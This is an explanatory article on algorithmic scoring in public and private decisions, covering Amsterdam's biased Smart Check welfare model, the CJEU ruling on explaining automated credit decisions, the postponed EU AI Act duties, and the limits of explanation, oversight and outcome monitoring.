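To correct the model, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. It gave less weight to the cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those of applicants who had not, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

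The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first test. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

The city could have foreseen the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A change from 50/50 to 7/93 has a PSI of about 1.1. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold would have corrected the excess, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

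Chance may have contributed to the gap. If half the applicants were women and about 15% of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a 22% gap means that roughly 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of bias against women, but the city could not conclude from it that the model was fair.

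Staff could read the model but could not see either pattern of bias in it. They could see how assets or past benefits changed a score, but not which groups had those features or which flagged people would turn out to be innocent. The city found both patterns by counting outcomes, and the second appeared only in the live trial. These outcomes were partly a matter of opinion, because an application counted as wrongly flagged when an investigator disagreed with the model, and the city admitted that its labelling was subjective.

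Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with the journalists, so they sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. It could allow audits elsewhere, but auditors would have to trust the organisation they were auditing, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

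Public documents may not reflect such findings. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use. Yet after an update in September 2025, it still described the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to almost all sensitive groups.

### What a scored person must be told

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her little except that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

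In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles anyone subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a firm cannot refuse to give one because its system is complex. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough.

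The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this.

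The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that satisfies the customer but does not describe the real decision. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the firm to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that the explanation could be checked. The Court did not require either. If a firm claims secrecy, an authority or court can examine the hidden material. Otherwise, the customer may have to accept the explanation without checking it or bring a complaint.

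The ruling covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are made solely by automated means. According to Amsterdam's register entry, employees reviewed every flagged application and made the final decision, so the ruling probably would not have covered Smart Check.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for credit, recruitment and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Human overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and override it. After a system goes on sale, the provider must keep collecting data on how it performs. A person seriously affected by a decision that relied on the system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision,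 even if a human made the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explaining fully automated decisions (GDPR) | Applies |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and disclosing deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
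| Interpretable output and human oversight, stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale, and explaining decisions that relied on a high-risk system | Not postponed by name, but probably without effect yet |

The consolidated text of *Article 113*, which sets the dates when the EU AI Act's provisions apply, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. The duty to monitor (Article 72) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) are in a later chapter, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are among those postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce either article before December 2027.

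High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city with a model like Rotterdam's could therefore have more than three years left to comply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

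Some unsupervised models will remain outside the high-risk rules. Under the amending regulation, quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function, so a model that detects bent toothbrush bristles would probably not count as high-risk.

### Whether current methods are good enough

Firms can already meet the GDPR duty by running the model again with different data, even if the model is opaque. SHAP values are a poor substitute, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they can fail to show how a score responds to a change. Choosing which counterfactuals to report is a harder problem. A model with 315 inputs may have thousands, and a firm could truthfully report one about debts while omitting one about language.

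Human oversight is the duty that existing methods are least able to satisfy. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps did not make up for this. Training may help, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations must still ensure that overseers are competent. But even a competent overseer cannot know whom the model missed if they see only the cases it flagged.

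Providers can meet the monitoring duty if outcomes become known and someone checks a random sample of the unflagged cases. The 2026 changes removed the requirement to follow an official template for monitoring plans, so a provider might try to rely on drift alarms, which would not detect a reversed correlation. Another change should help, because it gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary.

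There is a good case for judging a system mainly by its outcomes, because outcome counts do not depend on whether an explanation is faithful. In Amsterdam, they revealed problems that reading the Smart Check model had not. They also allow a model to be compared with the alternative, which in Amsterdam was the caseworkers the city went back to relying on after it dropped Smart Check. Those caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. An explanation of Smart Check could not have shown whether returning to them was an improvement.

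A serious drawback of relying on outcomes as a safeguard is that someone may have to be harmed first. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test partly avoided this problem by checking past applications without consequences, but the corrected model passed its test and then did badly in live use. A small trial with a rule for stopping early limits the harm, but chance affects its results more than those of a large trial.

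Outcome statistics also do little to help a person contest a decision. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had published a low error rate for every group, CK would not have learned why she was refused a €10 phone contract or whether the data about her were correct.
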